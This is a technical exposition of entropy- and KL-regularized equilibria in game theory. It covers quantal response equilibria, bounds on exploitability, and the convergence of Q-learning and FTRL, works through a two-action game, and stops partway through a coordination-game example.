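# Entropy- and KL-regularized learning and quantal response equilibria

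## Games, equilibria and the effect of a regularization penalty

In the study of learning in games, regularization means adding to each player's payoff a term that depends only on that player's own behaviour. Two common choices are an entropy bonus, which rewards a player for acting randomly, and a KL penalty, which penalizes a player for deviating from a fixed reference policy. Engineers add these terms to stabilize learning or to keep a system close to human behaviour. Because the added term changes what the players maximize, it also changes the equilibrium, the point at which no player has a reason to change policy. The unregularized game has a Nash equilibrium, while the game with an entropy bonus has a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* as a model of players who choose imperfectly. A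 KL penalty produces a related equilibrium that is shifted toward the reference policy.

### A game with two actions

A finite game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each of them, and a payoff function for each that gives a number for every combination of actions. In the simplest kind the players choose once and at the same time. Take two players, Row and Column, who each choose H or T. Row's payoffs are:

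| | Column plays H | Column plays T |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays H | 3 | −1 |
| Row plays T | −1 | 1 |

The game is zero-sum because Column receives the negative of Row's payoff. General-sum games do not have this restriction, so the players may have partly shared interests.

A policy gives the probability of each action in every situation a player could face during a game. Row and Column face only one situation, so each player's policy is a pair of probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. When some information is hidden, as in poker, a "situation" is what the player knows, not the full state of the game.

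Row plays H with probability p, and Column plays H with probability q. Row's expected payoff is 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 from H and 1 − 2q from T. Column's is 1 − 4p from H and 2p − 1 from T. A best response is a policy with the highest expected payoff against the others' policies. Row's best response is H if q is above 1/3 and T if q is below it. If q is exactly 1/3, both actions have the same expected payoff, so any mixture is a best response. Column wants to avoid a match, so its best response is H if p is below 1/3 and T if p is above it.

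A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, meaning that no player gains by deviating alone. This game has exactly one equilibrium. If either player chose an action with certainty, the other would exploit it, so both must mix. A player is willing to mix only when both actions have the same expected payoff, and this holds for both players only when p = 1/3 and q = 1/3. Row's expected payoff is then 1/3, which is the value of the game.

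Exploitability is the standard measure of how bad a policy is in a two-player zero-sum game, and Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) use it in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*. It is the payoff that a best-responding opponent gets against the policy, minus the payoff that the opponent would get in equilibrium. It is never negative, and it is zero only for equilibrium policies. If Row always plays H, Column's best response is T and Row earns −1 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1/3, so the exploitability is 4/3. If Row chooses by tossing a fair coin, Column's best response is again T, Row earns 0, and the exploitability is 1/3.

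Best responses are hard for a learning algorithm to work with. Row's best response jumps from "never H" to "always H" as q passes 1/3, and it is not unique at the equilibrium. Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013) give these problems as their reason for replacing the maximum with a smoothed one in *Penalty-Regulated Dynamics and Robust Learning Procedures in Games*. They subtract from the expected payoff a penalty that is strongly convex in the policy, so there is exactly one maximizer and it changes smoothly with the payoffs. The most common penalty of this kind is based on entropy.

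### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a policy π over n actions is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

with natural logarithms and the sum running over actions. It measures randomness. A policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0, and the uniform policy has the largest possible entropy, log n. For two actions that is 0.693; the Nash policy of 1/3 on H comes close to it, at 0.637.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from a reference policy ρ is

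KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)).

The KL divergence of a policy π from a reference policy ρ is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is largest when π favors the actions to which ρ gives the least probability. If ρ puts 0.8 on H and 0.2 on T, then always playing H has a divergence of log(1/0.8) = 0.223, while always playing T has one of log(1/0.2) = 1.609. If π sometimes takes an action that ρ never takes, the divergence is infinite.

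When ρ is uniform, KL(π ‖ ρ) equals log n − H(π). A KL penalty toward the uniform policy is therefore an entropy bonus minus a constant, which does not affect any player's choice. The entropy bonus is a special case of the KL penalty, so most of the results below need to be proved only once.

### Players who make errors

McKelvey and Palfrey started from statistical models of individual choice. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace these models to psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce, who studied how subjects judged which of two lights or sounds was more intense. The subjects were usually right, but their answers were partly random when the two were nearly equal. Applied to payoffs, the models imply that people choose better actions more often, and make mistakes that lose little payoff more often than mistakes that lose a lot.

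One way to get such behaviour is to let each player misperceive payoffs slightly. Suppose Row sees u(H) + τε(H) for one action and u(T) + τε(T) for the other, where u is the true expected payoff, the ε terms are random errors, and τ, the temperature, sets their size. Row picks whichever looks better, and so picks H when

ε(T) − ε(H) < (u(H) − u(T))/τ.

If the errors are independent draws from the extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the probability of H comes out as

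π(H) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(H) − u(T))/τ)).

With any number of actions the same assumption gives

π(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ exp(u(a′)/τ),

the logit response. Normally distributed errors would give a slightly different curve, the probit. Goeree and colleagues point out why the exponential is convenient. Luce's original rule made choice probabilities proportional to the payoffs themselves, which fails for negative payoffs and gives different answers when someone adds the same constant to every payoff, a change with no strategic meaning. The logit response has neither defect. As τ grows it approaches uniform play, and as τ shrinks to zero it approaches the best response.

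In a game, the payoffs u(a) depend on the actions of the other players, who also make errors. A QRE is a set of policies in which every player makes a quantal response, here a logit response, to the actual policies of the others. Players in a QRE make errors but have correct beliefs about how often others do. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists. They also proved that as the errors vanish, the logit QRE approaches Nash equilibria, and that in almost all games it selects one of them, which matters when a game has several.

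### Players who are paid for randomness

The same formula describes a player who makes no errors at all but has a different objective. Let the player choose π to maximize

Σ π(a)u(a) + τH(π),

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Attach a multiplier μ to that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

u(a) − τ log π(a) − τ − μ = 0.

Solve for the logarithm:

log π(a) = u(a)/τ − (1 + μ/τ).

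The bracket is the same for every action, so π(a) is proportional to exp(u(a)/τ), and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 fixes the constant. This is the logit response. It is the only maximum because the objective is strictly concave. The derivative of the entropy term goes to infinity as π(a) goes to zero, so giving an unused action a small enough probability always raises the objective, and the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative never binds.

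Entropy has that last feature, but not all penalties do. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, call penalties with an infinite slope at the edge of the probability simplex "steep" and contrast them with the squared penalty ½Σπ(a)², which can give bad actions zero probability. An entropy bonus keeps every action's probability positive. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses the bonus for this reason, because its method needs equilibria in which every action has positive probability.

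When every player receives the entropy bonus, a QRE is a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs include that bonus. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) defines QRE this way. For two-player zero-sum games, Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, connect McKelvey and Palfrey's Gumbel errors to a single problem in which Row maximizes, and Column minimizes, Row's expected payoff plus τ times Row's entropy minus τ times Column's entropy. The entropy terms make this objective strictly concave in Row's strategy and strictly convex in Column's, so the solution is unique for every positive τ, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also states. Games outside this class can have many QREs.

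Errors are the natural explanation for experimental subjects' choices, but a trained program does maximize payoff plus a bonus, because a programmer wrote the bonus into its objective. The two interpretations predict the same policy but measure its value differently. The maximum of payoff plus bonus is τ log Σ exp(u(a)/τ), which always exceeds the best payoff alone. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) gives an example with three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. At τ = 1, the value with the bonus is 1.680, although the policy takes the best action only 50.6% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the value drops to 1.0007 and the policy takes the best action 99.3% of the time. The training objective can therefore fall while the policy improves. Garrido-Merchán concludes that exploitability needs to be measured in the game without the bonus.

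### Adding a reference policy

With a KL penalty the player maximizes Σ π(a)u(a) − τKL(π ‖ ρ). The derivation changes in one place: log π(a) becomes log(π(a)/ρ(a)). Setting the derivative to zero gives

u(a) − τ log(π(a)/ρ(a)) − τ − μ = 0,

and therefore

π(a) = ρ(a) exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ ρ(a′) exp(u(a′)/τ).

The player multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor that grows with the action's payoff. The odds between two actions are their reference odds times exp of their payoff difference divided by τ. This is equivalent to an ordinary logit response after adding τ log ρ(a) to the payoff of each action a. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026), a study of learning such games from recorded data, uses this form in its proofs.

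Economists reached the formula through models of rational inattention, in which gathering information about the options lowers a decision maker's utility by an amount that depends on how much choices vary with the payoffs. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) derives a logit rule in which the log of each option's average choice probability shifts its payoff. An option whose average probability is zero drops out of the choice, as does an action that the reference policy never takes under KL regularization, however good that action is.

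When every player's objective includes a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy, the game's equilibrium is called a KL-regularized equilibrium. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) used a reference policy learned from human games. They note that if the reference policy is uniform, the equilibrium is a QRE.

### The worked game with a penalty

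For Row and Column the QRE conditions are

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(6q − 2)/τ)) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−(2 − 6p)/τ)).

A higher p lowers Column's q, and a lower q lowers Row's logit response. If one substitutes the formula for q into the formula for p, the right-hand side therefore falls as p rises, and it can equal p only once. That proves uniqueness for this game and gives a way to find the answer by repeated halving of an interval. (Merely feeding each logit response into the other does not settle on the answer at τ = 1; whether learning rules do better is a separate matter.)

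At τ = 1 the solution is p = 0.466 and q = 0.311, where each probability is the logit response to the other. Row expects 0.243 from H and 0.379 from T when q = 0.311, and the difference of −0.136 gives a logit probability of 0.466 for H. Column expects −0.865 from H and −0.068 from T when p = 0.466, and the difference of −0.797 gives 0.311.

| Added term | Row's probability of H | Column's probability of H | Exploitability of Row's policy | Exploitability of Column's policy |
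|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Nash) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.1 | 0.346 | 0.323 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 1 | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.266 | 0.045 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 10 | 0.521 | 0.472 | 0.375 | 0.554 |
| KL penalty toward 0.8 on H, τ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.795 | 0.129 |

The entropy bonus moves Row's policy from the Nash point toward a fair coin, but at τ = 1 it moves Column's policy away from a fair coin, from 0.333 to 0.311. Row now plays H more often than at the Nash point, which gives Column good reason to avoid H. In equilibrium, each policy reflects both the player's own bonus and the distortion that the bonus causes in the opponent's policy. Garrido-Merchán's worked game, which differs from this one only in a payoff of 2 for matching on H, shows the same pattern. Its Nash point is 0.4 for both players, and at τ = 1 the QRE is 0.489 for Row and 0.391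 for Column.

The effect is stronger when the reference policy plays H with probability 0.8. Both players are penalized for deviating from the reference, yet Column plays H with probability 0.269, which is further from the reference than the Nash policy is. Row stays near the reference, at 0.731, so Column gains more from avoiding H than it loses to the penalty. An opponent without the penalty would exploit Row's policy by always playing T, giving Row an expected payoff of −0.462 per game.

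A different reference policy would do no harm. If ρ puts probability 1/3 on H for both players, the equilibrium is 1/3 for both at every temperature, because both actions then have the same expected payoff and neither player can offset the penalty by moving away from ρ. The harm from a KL penalty therefore depends jointly on τ and the quality of the reference policy.

### Bounds on the loss

When the other players' policies are fixed, a player's policy π has expected payoff u(π). If b is a best reply to those policies, the player loses u(b) − u(π) by playing π instead of b.

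With an entropy bonus, π maximizes payoff plus bonus, so it does at least as well on that measure as always playing b. A certain action has no entropy. Hence

u(π) + τH(π) ≥ u(b) + 0,

which rearranges to

u(b) − u(π) ≤ τH(π) ≤ τ log n.

No player in a QRE can gain more than τ log n by deviating, so a QRE is an approximate Nash equilibrium. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* states the guarantee in this form for any number of players. In the worked game at τ = 1, the bound is 0.693, while Row could gain 0.063 by deviating and Column could gain 0.248.

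The logit formula also gives the exact loss. Since u(a) equals τ log π(a) plus a constant, the loss is τ(H(π) − log(1/π(b))). For Row at τ = 1, this is 0.691 − 0.628 = 0.063. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) proves an exact result of this kind for every finite game, with a separate temperature for each player.

The factor log n is small, but it reflects a real loss, not an artefact of the proof. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, and one has a payoff 5 higher than each of the others. At τ = 1, the logit response puts only 13% probability on the best action, because each of the other 999 gets a little. The player's expected loss is 4.35 out of a possible 5, compared with a bound of 6.91.

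For the KL penalty the comparison with b runs the same way, except that always playing b now has a cost, KL(b ‖ ρ) = log(1/ρ(b)):

u(π) − τKL(π ‖ ρ) ≥ u(b) − τ log(1/ρ(b)).

Since the divergence on the left is never negative,

u(b) − u(π) ≤ τ log(1/ρ(b)).

When ρ is uniform, the bound is again τ log n. Jacob and colleagues prove a version of the bound for their search algorithm in two-player zero-sum games. Their version uses the reference policy's least likely action instead of the best reply b, so it is somewhat weaker but does not require knowing b.

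As ρ(b) approaches zero, log(1/ρ(b)) grows without limit, so the KL bound does too, and it guarantees nothing once it exceeds the range of the payoffs. Actual losses also rise as ρ(b) falls. Suppose one of two actions pays 10 more than the other, but the reference policy takes it only once in a million times. At τ = 1 the player multiplies the reference odds by exp(10), about 22,000, and still takes the better action only 2.2% of the time, for a loss of 9.78. Roughly speaking, a player under a KL penalty rarely takes an action until its advantage reaches τ log(1/ρ(b)), which is 13.8 here. If people never make a certain strong move, a program with a KL penalty toward a policy that imitates them will hardly ever make it either.

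A weaker guarantee holds even then. The penalty is zero at the reference policy ρ, so the player's equilibrium policy π satisfies u(π) ≥ u(ρ) + τKL(π ‖ ρ). The player therefore does at least as well against the others' equilibrium policies as it would have done by playing ρ.

These losses are measured against the opponent a player faces in equilibrium, who also carries a penalty, whereas exploitability is measured against the worst-case opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, the value lies between what Row gets when Column best-responds and what Row could get by best-responding to Column. The gap between those two payoffs is the sum of the players' losses. The two exploitabilities therefore add up to the same sum, and neither can exceed it. At τ = 1, Row's loss of 0.063 and Column's loss of 0.248 add up to 0.311, as do their exploitabilities of 0.266 and 0.045. Row's loss is small, but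 its policy is the more exploitable of the two. Most of what Row could lose to a worst-case opponent is payoff that Column gives up in equilibrium for the sake of entropy, and that an opponent without the entropy bonus would collect.

Kubicek and colleagues bound exploitability from another direction, through the quality of the reference policies. If ε is the exploitability of the reference pair and R the size of the payoffs, the KL-regularized equilibrium of a matrix game has exploitability of at most

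ε + R√(4ε/τ).

This formula does not depend on rare actions. At the Nash point ε = 0, which explains why a reference policy there was harmless in the worked game. For the reference policy of 0.8 on H, the formula gives a number well above any payoff in the game, so it guarantees nothing. The formula is therefore useful for refining a policy that is already strong, but not when the reference policy is weak.

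### Games with a continuum of actions

The entropy bound fails when a player can choose any point on a line or surface, as with a bid, a price or an angle, because log n is then infinite. Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues (2026) derived a replacement for two-player zero-sum games in *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization in continuous games*. They measure error as the total the two players could gain by best-responding, which is the same sum of losses as above.

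For finite games with M actions for one player and N for the other, they show that the worst-case error is of order τ(log M + log N), so the simple argument cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. In continuous games, the error depends on the number of dimensions instead of the number of actions. If moving an action by a small distance r changes payoffs by at most Lr^α, the error is at most of order τ(d/α) log(L/τ), where d is the total number of dimensions of the two players' action spaces. Heuristically, a player who concentrated on the single best point would have an entropy of minus infinity, so the player spreads over a small region around it instead. Shrinking the region lowers the entropy in proportion to d, while enlarging it includes worse actions, and the bound reflects the best compromise. Their lower bound is of order τd/α, and it remains open whether the extra logarithm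 in the upper bound is necessary.

The error is smaller in smooth games. When the Nash equilibrium mixes over a few isolated points and payoffs fall off roughly quadratically around each one, the error is τd/2 plus terms of order τ². The regularized policy is approximately Gaussian near each point, and each of the d dimensions contributes τ/2 to the error.

### Symbols for the temperature

Authors use different symbols for the temperature, and some write its inverse instead. Kubicek and colleagues use η for the weight on the penalty, so a large η keeps players close to the reference policy. *Beyond Pessimism* and *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) use η for the inverse of that weight, so a large η lets players move further from the reference policy. Jacob and colleagues write λ for the weight and τ for the reference policy.

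| Source | Symbol | Relation to the temperature τ |
|---|---|---|
| Cen, Wei and Chi; *Blind Inverse Game Theory* | τ | the same |
| *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* | T | the same, one per player |
| Jacob and colleagues | λ | the same |
| Kubicek and colleagues | η | the same |
| Goeree and colleagues; Garrido-Merchán | λ | 1/τ, called precision |
| Nguyen and colleagues | β | 1/τ |
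| *Beyond Pessimism*; *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* | η | 1/τ |

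## Q-learning with softmax exploration in competitive games

In the worked game at τ = 1, repeatedly replacing each player's policy with the logit response to the other's does not lead to the QRE. Most learning algorithms instead adjust each policy a little at a time as payoffs come in. In zero-sum games, these algorithms reach the QRE if their payoffs include an entropy bonus, or if they discount old payoffs in a way that has the same effect. Without either, they circle the Nash equilibrium indefinitely.

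### Learning without a penalty

Suppose each player keeps a running total y(a) of what each action a would have earned so far, and plays each action with probability proportional to exp(y(a)). In continuous time the policy then changes according to

dπ(a)/dt = π(a)[u(a) − Σ π(a′)u(a′)].

An action gains probability while it earns more than the player's current average. Evolutionary game theorists call this equation the replicator dynamics. It is also a case of follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), a family of learning rules in which the player picks the policy π that maximizes Σ π(a)y(a) minus a convex function h(π), the regularizer. The exponential rule results when h is the negative entropy.

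In the worked game, the equation is simplest in terms of log-odds:

d/dt log(p/(1−p)) = 6q − 2 and d/dt log(q/(1−q)) = 2 − 6p.

Suppose both players start by choosing H or T with equal probability. Column plays H more than a third of the time, so Row shifts toward H, while Column shifts toward T to avoid a match. Once q falls below 1/3, Row also shifts toward T, and once p falls below 1/3, Column shifts back toward H. The sum KL(1/3 ‖ p) + KL(1/3 ‖ q), which measures the distance from the Nash equilibrium, stays constant, so the players never get closer to it. Both p and q oscillate between 0.144 and 0.570, and one cycle takes about 5.0 units of time. When p is 0.144, Row's exploitability is 0.758, more than twice its starting value.

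The time average of play converges to the equilibrium. Row's log-odds return to their starting value after each circuit, so the average of 6q − 2 over the circuit is zero and the average of q is 1/3. The same argument gives 1/3 for p. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that under FTRL with any regularizer of this kind, a suitable distance to the equilibrium stays constant and the time average of play converges to the set of Nash equilibria. Their proof covers every two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium using all actions.

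With more actions, the paths need not close into loops, but almost every path still returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, extended this result from one-shot games to sequential games with hidden information. They proved that a system equivalent to the learning rule preserves volume and that its paths stay within a bounded region. A small cloud of starting points therefore keeps its volume as it moves and must eventually overlap its earlier positions. They also note that the good behaviour of the average is of limited use in large games, where a neural network represents the policy and averaging past policies is difficult.

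### Regularizing the update and regularizing the payoff

FTRL uses a regularizer, often entropy, but does not converge to a QRE because the regularizer acts on a total payoff that keeps growing. After time t, an action's total payoff is t times its average payoff, apart from the initial value. Dividing the player's objective by t leaves the average payoff minus h(π)/t, where h is the regularizer, so the regularizer's weight shrinks as t grows. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that any point to which FTRL converges is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A stronger regularizer slows learning but does not change the equilibrium.

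A payoff penalty, by contrast, keeps its full weight throughout learning. Perolat and colleagues subtract τ log(π(a)/ρ(a)) from a player's reward for taking action a, where ρ is a reference policy, and add the corresponding term for the opponent's action, which keeps the game zero-sum. They then run FTRL on the new rewards. The distance to the modified game's equilibrium falls at a rate of at least τ times the sum of the players' KL divergences from it, so the policies themselves converge. They converge to the KL-regularized equilibrium, which depends on τ and ρ. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with a matching game in which one of the two matches pays 10 and the other 1. The Nash policies put probability 11/13 on the action with the smaller prize, and as the penalty's weight rises from 0.5 to 10, the learners converge to policies further from Nash.

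"Entropy-regularized learning" can mean regularizing only the update or regularizing the payoff. Regularizing only the update makes the policy circle the Nash equilibrium endlessly, while regularizing the payoff makes it converge to a different equilibrium.

### Q-learning with softmax choice

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of each action's value. With only one situation to act in, the update is

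Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[u(a) − Q(a)],

where α is the learning rate and u(a) is the action's expected payoff against the others' current policies. The agent then chooses by a softmax rule, with π(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ). Nobody has added an entropy bonus to the payoff, but the rule behaves as though someone had. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, derive this as follows.

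In continuous time the update becomes dQ(a)/dt = α[u(a) − Q(a)]. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

dπ(a)/dt = (π(a)/τ)[dQ(a)/dt − Σ π(a′) dQ(a′)/dt].

The softmax formula also implies that Q(a) equals τ log π(a) plus a constant that is the same for every action. Substituting both expressions for Q removes it from the equation:

dπ(a)/dt = (α/τ) π(a)[u(a) − Σ π(a′)u(a′) − τ(log π(a) − Σ π(a′) log π(a′))].

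Leonardos and colleagues rescale time to remove the factor α/τ. This leaves the replicator equation with an extra term that raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. The policy stops changing only when u(a) − τ log π(a) is the same for all actions, which is the condition for a logit response. If this condition holds for every player, the policies form a QRE.

The extra term arises because Q-learning gives less weight to older payoffs. Q(a) is an average of past payoffs in which a payoff received s units of time ago has weight αe^(−αs), whereas FTRL adds up all past payoffs with equal weight. Both rules choose by softmax, so softmax choice alone does not lead to a QRE. In each discrete step of Q-learning, the new policy is proportional to π(a)^(1−α) exp(αu(a)/τ), and the exponent 1 − α slightly flattens the old policy π.

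In the worked game, exploration adds a pull toward zero to each player's log-odds:

d/dt log(p/(1−p)) = 6q − 2 − τ log(p/(1−p)),

and likewise for Column. The table follows both versions from fair coins, using the rescaled unit of time.

| Time | No exploration: p | No exploration: q | τ = 1: p | τ = 1: q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
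| 3 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

Without exploration, the players are almost back at their starting point by time 5. With τ = 1, they settle at the QRE of 0.466 and 0.311 in less than one turn around it. With τ = 0.1, they spiral toward the QRE for that τ. Near it, each turn takes about 4.7 units of time and reduces their distance from it by about 38%.

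### The convergence theorem

Leonardos and colleagues prove convergence for weighted zero-sum network games, which include all two-player zero-sum games. In a network game, each link between two players is a two-player game. A player uses the same policy on all its links and receives the sum of the payoffs. The game is weighted zero-sum if each player can be assigned a positive weight so that the weighted payoffs always add up to zero. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar note in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) that security games and some resource allocation problems have this kind of structure.

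By the theorem, if every player has a positive temperature, the game has exactly one QRE, and the Q-learning dynamics converge to it exponentially fast from any starting point that gives every action positive probability. The temperatures may differ between players and need no tuning.

The proof tracks the KL divergence of each player's current policy π from its QRE policy π*, that is, KL(π* ‖ π). Inserting the learning equation into its time derivative gives

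Σ (π(a) − π*(a))[u(a) − τ log π(a)].

At the QRE, u*(a) − τ log π*(a) is the same for every action, where u* is the expected payoff against the others' QRE policies. Since the differences π(a) − π*(a) add up to zero, multiplying them by this constant and summing also gives zero, so it can be subtracted without changing anything. The derivative then splits into a payoff part,

Σ (π(a) − π*(a))[u(a) − u*(a)],

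and an entropy part,

−τ[KL(π* ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ π*)].

The payoff parts cancel across players. With two players, multiplying them out leaves only payoffs at complete pairs of policies, such as Row's current policy against Column's QRE policy, and the players' weighted payoffs add up to zero at each pair. With more players, the terms don't pair up so simply, so Leonardos and colleagues use an earlier result that any such game has the same payoffs as one in which every link is constant-sum and the constants cancel.

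Only the entropy terms remain, so the weighted total of the KL divergences falls at a rate equal to the sum, over players, of weight times temperature times the symmetrized divergence in the brackets. That rate is at least the lowest temperature times the current total, which gives the exponential bound. The QRE is also unique, because the dynamics would be stationary at a second QRE, but the total falls everywhere except at π*. When all temperatures are zero, the rate is zero, so the total stays constant in the unpenalized game.

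In the worked game at τ = 1, the total falls from 0.076 to 0.010 after one unit of time and to 0.0014 after two. It decays at about twice the guaranteed rate because the two divergences in the brackets are nearly equal when play is close to the QRE.

The bound gives slower convergence at low temperatures partly because time has been rescaled. If all players share the same α and τ, one unit of rescaled time equals τ/α units of the algorithm's own time, and the bound becomes e^(−αt), which does not depend on τ. A low temperature makes the players circle more often before they settle. It also makes each discrete update larger, since a step moves the log-odds by α/τ times the payoff difference. The continuous-time theorem therefore describes the actual algorithm only if α is small compared with τ.

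The model also idealizes real systems in two ways. The game has a single situation, with no sequence of moves, and every player learns the expected payoff of every action, including those it did not take. For players who observe only the payoff of the action they took, Coucheney and colleagues describe a common remedy: update only that action's value and divide the correction by the action's probability, so that rarely chosen actions get larger corrections.

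### When only some players explore

If a player's temperature is zero, the rate has no entropy term for that player, and nothing pulls the player's policy toward a particular point. The step that subtracted zero can also fail, because a player who doesn't explore may give some actions probability zero in equilibrium, which turns the equality into an inequality.

In two-player games, exploration by one player can be enough for convergence. Leonardos and colleagues calculate the resting points for games with two actions per player, and their simulations converge to them. In the worked game with only Row exploring, Column stops adjusting only when it is indifferent, which requires p = 1/3, so Row ends up at its Nash policy despite its own exploration. Column's policy shifts instead, to q = 1/3 − 0.116τ. At τ = 1, q is 0.218 and exploitability is 0.231. Above τ = 2.89, Column always plays T,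 and Row's policy approaches equal probabilities as τ increases.

In larger networks, exploration by only some of the players may not lead every run to the same outcome. Leonardos and colleagues simulated players in a line, each of whom wants to match the next player and mismatch the previous one. A fixed player at one end always plays H, and one at the other end always plays T. With three learners in between, the outer two play T in equilibrium and the middle one is indifferent. The middle player's choice still affects its neighbours, who earn 2 − 2x and 2x if it plays H with probability x. In a version with seven learners and no exploration, the indifferent players settled on different mixtures in each of 100 runs. When only the first three explored, the fourth and sixth still settled on different mixtures from run to run. When all seven explored, every run reached the same QRE.

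This makes exploration a way to choose among equilibria. In 50 runs with three learners, Leonardos and colleagues varied the exploration rates and then reduced them to zero. The middle player ended near x = 0.5, and its neighbours shared the payoff almost equally. Leonardos and colleagues have no general theorem about which equilibrium the process selects as exploration vanishes.

### Smooth fictitious play and potential games

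Economists reached similar dynamics from fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of the opponents' past play. Park and colleagues list the classes of games in which ordinary fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium: two-player zero-sum games, potential games, two-player games where one player has only two actions, "one-against-all" games, and zero-sum network games.

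Fudenberg and Levine studied smooth fictitious play, also called stochastic fictitious play, which replaces the best response with a smoothed one such as the logit response. Players apply the penalty to average payoffs rather than to a growing total, so it keeps its full weight and the rest points are QREs. According to Coucheney and colleagues, Hofbauer and Sandholm generalized the link between Gumbel errors and the entropy bonus by showing that payoff errors from any distribution with a smooth and positive density produce the same choices as some deterministic penalty.

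Coucheney and colleagues' penalty-regulated dynamics combine a smoothed best response with discounted totals of past payoffs. When the penalty is the entropy, their equation is the one Leonardos and colleagues later analysed, with the discount rate acting as the temperature. Discounting keeps the totals bounded in any finite game, so the probability of every action stays above some positive level, but that alone does not guarantee convergence.

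Their convergence result covers potential games, in which a single function U changes by exactly what a player gains by deviating. Drivers choosing routes through a congested network are a typical case. Every player's adjustment tends to raise U plus τ times the sum of the players' entropies, and this total rises until the players reach a QRE, so they cannot cycle. In zero-sum games, by contrast, the payoff parts cancel. A potential game may have several QREs. In an example with two players and two actions, Coucheney and colleagues find a single stable QRE at high temperatures. Below about 0.935 it becomes unstable and two new stable ones appear, which approach the game's two strict Nash equilibria as the temperature goes to zero. The QRE the learners reach then depends on where they start, which cannot happen under the zero-sum theorem. Other general-sum games allow behaviour that fits neither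 pattern.

### Learning under persistent noise

Learning from sampled play adds random errors to the payoffs. Shrinking the learning rate over time averages these errors out but makes learning very slow, so practitioners often keep it constant. *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies how FTRL behaves when the noise persists.

The answer depends on whether the payoff term from the convergence proof cancels exactly. If it does, as in two-player zero-sum games, Lotidis and colleagues call the game null-monotone. Noise then stops the circling and pushes play outward. In continuous time, if the equilibrium uses all actions and the noise acts in every direction, the expected time to move a little further from the equilibrium is finite, while the expected time to get a little closer is infinite. In their simulations with entropic regularization,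 play drifts to the extremes of the policy space.

In a strongly monotone game, the payoff part is at most −μ times the squared distance between the two sets of policies. Play then concentrates around the equilibrium. It moves away infinitely often but always returns, and its typical distance from the equilibrium is proportional to the size of the noise divided by √μ. In discrete time with a constant learning rate, a smaller rate also keeps play closer to the equilibrium.

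The results of Lotidis and colleagues suggest what an entropy bonus would do, although they do not analyse one. Adding the bonus to a two-player zero-sum game contributes exactly the entropy part of the convergence proof, which makes the game strongly monotone with μ of at least τ. Their theorems do not apply directly, because they assume that payoff gradients vary smoothly everywhere, and the entropy's gradient is infinite where an action has probability zero. On this reasoning, lowering the temperature moves the QRE closer to the Nash equilibrium but also weakens the pull that keeps noisy learners near the QRE. Halving τ would widen their scatter by a factor of about 1.4 unless the learning rate were also reduced.

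## Games with several equilibria, and games where learning never settles

In the proof that Q-learning converges in zero-sum games, the players' payoff terms cancel, leaving only the entropy terms. In general-sum games the payoff terms remain. The game can then have several QREs, so the outcome depends on where learning starts, or a single QRE that learning never reaches. A high enough temperature prevents both problems, but often only by making the players nearly ignore their payoffs.

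### A coordination game

Suppose two players, Row and Column, each choose A or B, and both get a payoff of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. The game has three Nash equilibria, in which both players choose A, both choose B, or both toss a fair coin. Each player's expected payoff is 1 in the first two and ½ in the third.

If Row plays A with probability p and Column with probability q, Row expects q from A and 1 − q from B. The QRE conditions are

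p = 1/(1 + exp(−(2q − 1)/τ)) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/τ)).

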